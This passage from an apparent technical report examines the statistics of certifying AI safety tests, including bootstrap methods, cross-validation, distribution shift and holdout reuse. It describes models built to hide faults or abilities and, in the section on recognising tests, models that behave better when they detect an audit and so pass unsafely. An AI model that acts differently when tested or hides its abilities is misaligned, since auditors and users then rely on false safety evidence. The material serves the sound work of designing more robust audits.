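The tester therefore needs 59 unsafe cases, none of which passes. With 20 cases and no passes, the upper bound is 13.9%. Zhu and Chang report the same bound for false alarms, after their method flagged none of 20 healthy components as faulty. That bound met their limit of 20% but would not support a claim of 5%.

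A test with a low false-pass rate can easily fail a check with 59 cases. It is more likely to succeed if the tester allows a few false passes and adds cases to compensate.

| Unsafe cases | Passes allowed | Chance of success if f = 5% | If f = 3% | If f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 17% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 23% | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 32% | 93% |

The bound applies to the average false-pass rate across unsafe models of the kind the tester drew. It doesn't limit the worst-case rate. If half of these models pass 8% of the time and the rest never do, the average is 4%, but the worst-case rate is at least 8%. Running the test 59 times on one model, with new prompts each time, bounds the rate for that model alone.

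The test cases should also have failure rates close to the limit. With a judge that misses half of all failures, the 299-prompt test passes a model exactly at the limit 22% of the time. But if the 59 built models fail on 5% of prompts, there is a 97% chance that the test rejects all of them and the judge's fault goes unnoticed.

It is hard to train a model to fail exactly 1% of the time, so a tester can instead take a very safe model and replace its answer with a bad one on a random 1% of prompts. This gives a failure rate of 1% or slightly more. But these failures are scattered at random, whereas a real model may fail mainly on one type of prompt.

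### Variants of one model

The calculation of 59 assumes that the cases are independent, but making many variants of one model is much easier than making independent cases. If a test gets one variant wrong, it may get the others wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a test passes every unsafe model from 10% of model families and none from the rest. A tester who builds 59 unsafe variants within one randomly chosen family has a 90% chance of seeing no passes. If the tester instead takes one unsafe model from each of 59 randomly chosen families, that chance is 0.2%.

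The 56 models in the main experiments of *AuditBench* all derive from Llama 3.3 70B. If a test caught all 56 and they were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 5.2%. If the four versions of each fault always gave the same result, only 14 cases would be independent and the bound would be 19%. Neither bound would cover faults in other base models. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool 16 times on every model, which gives a better estimate for that model but adds no new cases.

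Zhu and Chang handled this problem by basing their main claim on the number of components rather than the number of results. They had 54 results without a false alarm, which would give an upper bound of 5.4% on the false alarm rate, but these came from only 20 components at different levels of demand.

The fMRI study had a similar limitation. Each set of 1,000 analyses drew its groups from 198 people, enough for only nine separate groups of 20. The measured error rates are precise for those people but less so for people in general, so it helps that the problem also appeared at other sites.

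### Built cases and natural ones

A test may catch models that were deliberately made unsafe more easily than models that became unsafe by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model. In one of their examples, the hidden fault was that the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue came from the training examples, and a fault that arose by accident might leave no such clue. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise warn that models following secret instructions may be easier to catch than ones that deceive on their own.

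Models deliberately built to hide their abilities can also be harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident. The team that built the models for Taylor and colleagues was trying to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. A model that learned the behaviour by accident might hide its abilities less skilfully, or might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying audit tools on models built in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these will best resemble future models. They used 12 of their 56 models to develop their tools. A tester checking a claimed false-pass rate should leave out any models used to develop the tools, and report results separately for each type of model.

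## What a check without fresh data cannot show

Building unsafe models and running them through a test is slow. Checking a claimed error rate using only the results the tester already has would take much less work. Such a reanalysis can correct some errors in the calculation, but it can't supply information missing from the results.

### The double bootstrap

The most ambitious method of this kind is the double bootstrap, which estimates the bootstrap's own coverage and adjusts the pass mark accordingly. Chang and Hall (2014), in *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation*, trace its use for confidence intervals to Hall in 1986 and Beran in 1987 and 1988. McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference*, describe a version that adjusts the percentile. For an upper bound with a nominal level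 of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 resamples from the test results and compute the score of each, as in the ordinary bootstrap.
2. Draw 2,000 further resamples from each of those resamples and compute their scores too.
3. Treat the observed score as the truth. Count how often it lies below the 95th percentile of the second-level scores. This share estimates the coverage of the ordinary bootstrap bound.
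4. If the share isn't 95%, find the smallest percentile that makes it 95%.
5. Use that percentile of the first-level scores as the upper bound.

In the earlier example with 300 trials and a 5% limit, the ordinary percentile bootstrap allows up to 9 failures and passes a boundary model 6.5% of the time. After 9 failures, the double bootstrap replaces the 95th percentile with roughly the 98th or 99th, depending on how the software treats ties. The bound is then at least 5%, so the double bootstrap allows at most 8 failures. The false-pass rate falls to 3.4%, the same as for the Clopper–Pearson rule.

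The theoretical guarantees are strongest for smooth scores and continuous data. According to Chang and Hall, the double bootstrap shrinks the coverage error by a further factor of order n^(−1/2) for one-sided bounds and 1/n for two-sided intervals. They also found better coverage in simulations with only 20 observations from skewed distributions. Drawing one second-level resample from each first-level one saves computing time but doesn't reduce the order of the coverage error. McCarthy and colleagues prove similar results for regression slopes, but their theorem requires a continuous outcome, so it doesn't cover pass/fail scores.

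The double bootstrap can sometimes correct a method that is wrong even in large samples. *Bootstrap Inference in the Presence of Bias* (2022) shows that the double bootstrap can restore valid tests for some biased estimators, even when the data don't allow a consistent estimate of the bias. The tester still has to show that the estimator meets the conditions of the proof.

Both layers of resampling draw on the same results, so the double bootstrap cannot reveal kinds of failure that the original sample missed. If a model has no failures in 500 trials, no resample at either level contains one, so the upper bound is zero and the estimated coverage is 100%. But a model that fails once in 500 trials on average produces such a sample 37% of the time, so the bound's true coverage for that model is at most 63%. If the sample contains one or two failures, more than 5% of the first-level resamples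 contain none, so no choice of percentile brings the estimated coverage up to 95%.

Agarwal, Milner and colleagues (2014), in *Knowing When You're Wrong*, met this problem in software that answers database queries from a sample of the rows. For Facebook queries for the smallest or largest value, the bootstrap's error estimates failed 86% of the time. To detect such failures, the researchers cut the sample into separate pieces, each a genuine small sample of the original data, and compared the actual variation between pieces with the bootstrap's estimates. They did this at three increasing sizes and extrapolated to the full sample. They decided against checking the bootstrap with another bootstrap because the check might fail in the same cases.

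This check misjudged 6.4% of 250 queries from the video company Conviva and 8.4% of 250 from Facebook. It used 100 pieces at each size, which is easy with a million rows, but splitting a 300-trial safety test into 100 pieces would leave only three trials in each.

### Two models with the same results

No better method of reanalysis can remove the blind spot in a sample without failures. The reason is the same as for agents with rare, large losses. Imagine a model that never fails and another that gives the same answers except that it fails on a random one in 500 prompts. Under a 0.2% limit, the second model is a boundary case. It gets through 500 prompts without a failure with probability 0.998^500, or about 37%, and the tester then has exactly the same answers as from the flawless model. Any calculation on those answers must give the same verdict for both. Therefore

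P(pass | fails once in 500) ≥ 0.3675 × P(pass | never fails).

If the false-pass rate is at most 5%, the flawless model can pass at most 0.05/0.3675, or 13.6%, of the time. This limit applies to a bootstrap, a Bayesian model or an AI agent that rereads every answer. New trials do help. The tester needs 997 more, for a total of 1,497, to bring the boundary model's chance of a clean record below 5%.

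Kaur makes the same point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Relabelling or aggregating the results cannot increase the evidence they contain about the model. Here the clean record is 2.7 times as likely if the model never fails as it is if the model fails at a rate of one in 500, and no reanalysis can raise that factor.

A tester might reread the 500 answers and find several near misses, which would be a reason for concern. But to estimate the rate of real failures from near misses, the tester has to assume how the two are related, and can't test that assumption on a sample without failures. A stricter scoring rule could count the near misses as failures, but Kaur points out that the test would then measure the rate of a different event.

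The same argument applies to the parts of a test, such as an AI judge. If the judge flags none of 500 answers, the answers may contain no failures, or the judge may have missed every failure. The tester can't tell which is true by reanalysing the judge's verdicts.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation lets a tester tune a judge and estimate its error rate without collecting fresh data. The tester divides the labelled answers into K groups, tunes the judge on all but one group, and tests it on the group left out. After K rounds, each leaving out a different group, every answer has been used once to test a judge that wasn't tuned on it. The average error is an unbiased estimate of the error rate for a judge tuned on K − 1 groups. A certificate also requires an estimate of how uncertain that average is, which is hard to get from cross-validation.

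Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of this variance for every distribution of the data. Suppose there are n errors, with m in each group. Write σ² for the variance of one error, ω for the covariance of two errors in the same group, and γ for that of two errors in different groups. The variance of the average is

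σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n.

They show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of two errors. Let a be the total weight on squared errors, b the weight on pairs within a group, and c the weight on pairs from different groups, all suitably scaled. If μ is the true average error, the estimator's expected value is

a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).

Matching the true variance requires a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But μ² drops out only if a, b and c add up to 0, so no weights meet both conditions.

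For example, when all pairs of errors have the same small correlation, the errors tend to rise and fall together. One data set contains only one such shift, which looks just like a different true error rate. With 300 errors and a correlation of only 0.005, the variance of their average is 2.5 times what it would be if the errors were independent. A one-sided test that ignores the correlation has an error rate of about 15% instead of 5%.

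Bengio and Grandvalet explain that splitting the same data differently doesn't help, because the errors still aren't independent. In their experiments, ignoring the correlations between errors could cause a bias about as large as the variance. The theorem doesn't rule out estimates that work well for particular kinds of data. It also doesn't apply if the tester has several independent training and test sets, because γ is then zero and an unbiased estimator exists.

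### Gaps in the sample and in the labels

An overall certificate gives little information about rare kinds of use. deVadoss considers a system that fails 15% of the time for a group making up 1% of its use, and 2% of the time for everyone else. With a 5% limit and a nominal level of 2.5%, a 400-trial audit certifies the system 85% of the time. The certificate is correct for the overall failure rate, which is 2.1%, but only about four of the trials come from the small group. Certifying that group separately would take 312 trials from it if an acceptable system is to pass 80% of the time. Collecting those 312 by sampling at random from all use would take 31,200 trials.

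The mix of requests can also change. If a model fails on 1% of coding requests and 12% of medical ones, its overall rate is 2.1% when 90% of requests are about coding and the rest are medical, but 6.5% when the two are evenly split. A tester who knows the new mix can still use the old results by reweighting them. deVadoss proves that the overall rate can change by at most the share of requests that moved times the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. In this example, that limit is 40% × 11 points, or 4.4 points, which equals the actual change.

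Reweighting fails if the new requests include kinds that the test never covered. Kaur notes that a model's harmful answers could all come from requests that are very rare in the test but make up most of its real use. A test that finds no harmful answers then sets no upper limit on the harm rate in use. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. This comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary use.

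A developer who chooses the mix can exploit this gap. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of request. In 421 of them, the true failure rate was above the limit. These unsafe deployments passed 0.2% of the time on average when developers reported the mix honestly, and 45.7% of the time when developers could report any mix without a penalty, even though the audit's arithmetic was correct in both cases.

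Label errors can stay hidden in a similar way. If human raters and the AI judge both overlook the same fifth of all failures, they may agree on every answer. With a 1% limit, a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% then passes the 299-trial rule 9.1% of the time instead of 5%. More labels from the same raters wouldn't expose the problem.

Contaminated prompts, which the model has already seen in training, have a similar effect. Suppose a model has learned acceptable answers to 239 of 299 test prompts but fails on 1% of new ones. Only the other 60 prompts test how it handles new material, so it passes with no failures 55% of the time. When it passes, its results look the same as those of a model that learned to behave well in general.

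### Simulators and semi-synthetic data

If a simulator leaves out the cause of an error, running it more often can't reveal that error. Van Rooyen's test for whether responses fall into two distinct states is an example. In data simulated to vary smoothly, the unrevised test wrongly reported two states in 989 of 12,000 data sets. Of those errors, 651 came from the 1,000 data sets in which the test items differed most in how strong a stimulus had to be to produce a response. The test assumed that this threshold was the same for all items. A simulator built on the same assumption would have left out the cause of these 651 errors.

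Semi-synthetic data, such as real results with planted failures, are a compromise between simulated and real data. They keep features that the designer might not have thought to simulate, such as the judge's tendency to flag certain harmless phrases. But they can contain only the kinds of prompts in the original sample, and the simulated false-pass rate can be too low if the planted failures don't cluster as real ones do.

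### Models that recognise the test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail less often in the test than in use. deVadoss calculated the effect for an audit of 400 trials with a 5% limit and a nominal level of 2.5%, where the model's failure rate is 60% lower on test items that it recognises. The model is unsafe in every case in the table, which gives the probability that the audit certifies it.

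| Share of test items recognised | True failure rate 6% | True failure rate 8% | True failure rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 25% | 1.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 0.5% | <0.1% |
| 75% | 33.0% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 74.3% | 37.1% | 12.2% |

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 6% but fails only 2.4% of test items because it recognises every one. Its results have the same distribution as those of a safe model that fails 2.4% of the time everywhere, so no reanalysis can tell the two models apart. A bigger audit of the same kind is even more likely to pass the unsafe model, which would pass more than 99.9% of the time with 1,600 trials.

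deVadoss's remedy is a sealed audit. Before the model receives any real requests, the auditor randomly chooses which of them to score and publishes an encrypted record of the choice, which can't be altered later. The model can't tell which requests count, so it fails on them as often as on the others, and the probability of certifying the model with a 6% failure rate stays at 0.2%. This works only if an independent party scores the answers afterwards and the model can't detect the scoring. These figures come from calculations with assumed recognition rates. They don't measure how often real models recognise tests or how much their behaviour changes.

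### What old results can still establish

Refuting a claimed error rate is much easier than confirming it. The claim covers every unsafe model, so one plausible unsafe model that passes too often disproves it. For the percentile bootstrap with 300 trials, the binomial formula disproves the claim without any data. Van Rooyen used simulation to refute a nominal 95% interval in a revised version of the two-state test. In six of twelve settings, the interval contained the average value of its own statistic in fewer than 90% of data sets.

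Comparing two methods on the same results can expose a problem too, but it may not show which method to trust. According to *Improving the Reliability of Bootstrap Tests*, when the bootstrap gives a very different p-value from the standard large-sample formula, the formula is almost certainly inaccurate, but the bootstrap may be inaccurate as well.

A tester can also rank methods without fresh data by running them all on the same simulated results. The ranking holds for data like those in the simulation. Old results are often enough to find coding errors. deVadoss wrote a separate program that recalculated the main statistics from the saved results, so a mistake in the original program would have caused a mismatch.

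### Reusing a sealed test set

Reusing a test set is dangerous when a developer learns from each result. In Mahato and Dhungana's simulation, choosing the best of 20 inadequate candidates and testing it on the same data raised the rate of false validations to 43%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to reuse a sealed test set, or holdout, safely by limiting what the developer learns about it.

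The Thresholdout algorithm controls the developer's access to the holdout. The developer works freely on a separate training set and may ask whether an average measured there also holds on the holdout. If the two averages are close, the algorithm only confirms this. If they aren't, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the holdout size n, as long as the number of times the averages disagree grows no faster than n².

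These growth rates leave out large constants. Under one theorem behind the method, it would take about 51 million items to guarantee an error below one percentage point with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution and chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

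Another of their theorems is more useful for certification. If a developer has received k yes-or-no answers about the sealed set, the chance of a false pass is at most 2^k times the test's nominal level. After ten such answers, the nominal level has to be about 0.005% to keep the false-pass rate below 5%. If the limit on the failure rate is 1%, a pass then requires 988 prompts without a failure instead of 299.

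Reusing a test set takes fewer prompts if the developer hears only whether each model passed. Until one passes, the answer is always "fail", so the developer's next model can't depend on which prompts the set contains. Ten attempts at a nominal level of 0.5% each then have a combined false-pass rate of at most 5%. The same 528 prompts are enough for all ten attempts, whereas a new set for each would take 5,280. This works only if the developer never sees the prompts or the failure counts. Keeping them hidden protects only against learning from the test, and the set can still have unrepresentative prompts or wrong labels.

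### How much fresh data each question needs

The zero-failure formula gives the minimum amount of fresh data needed to answer most of the remaining questions. The table uses a 1% limit on the failure rate and 95% confidence, and assumes independent observations.

| Open question | Fresh data | Smallest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model do well only because it had seen the prompts? | Prompts written after its training | 299 without a failure |
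| Is the model safe for a group that makes up 1% of its use? | Requests from that group | 299 without a failure; about 29,900 if drawn from all use |
| Does real use include kinds of request that the test lacks? | Real requests, which need no scoring | 299 without a new kind, to show that new kinds make up less than 1% |
| Do the judge and the human raters miss the same failures? | Failures confirmed by a more reliable method | 59, all of which the judge and the raters catch, to show that they miss fewer than 5% |
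| Is the simulated false-pass rate of 5% too low? | Independent unsafe models | 59, none of which passes |
| Does the model behave better when it recognises a test? | Real requests that an auditor selects in secret | 299 without a failure, to show that the model is safe in use |

Allowing one exception raises the required number of cases from 299 to 473 and from 59 to 93. Rare failures are also hard to collect. If a model fails 1% of the time, finding 59 failures means checking about 5,900 answers with the more reliable method.

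A secret sample of real requests, scored by that method, could settle several of these questions, but a developer can collect one only when the model has users, such as during a limited release. The result would apply to the people in that release, and the developer would need a new sample if the wider public used the model differently.
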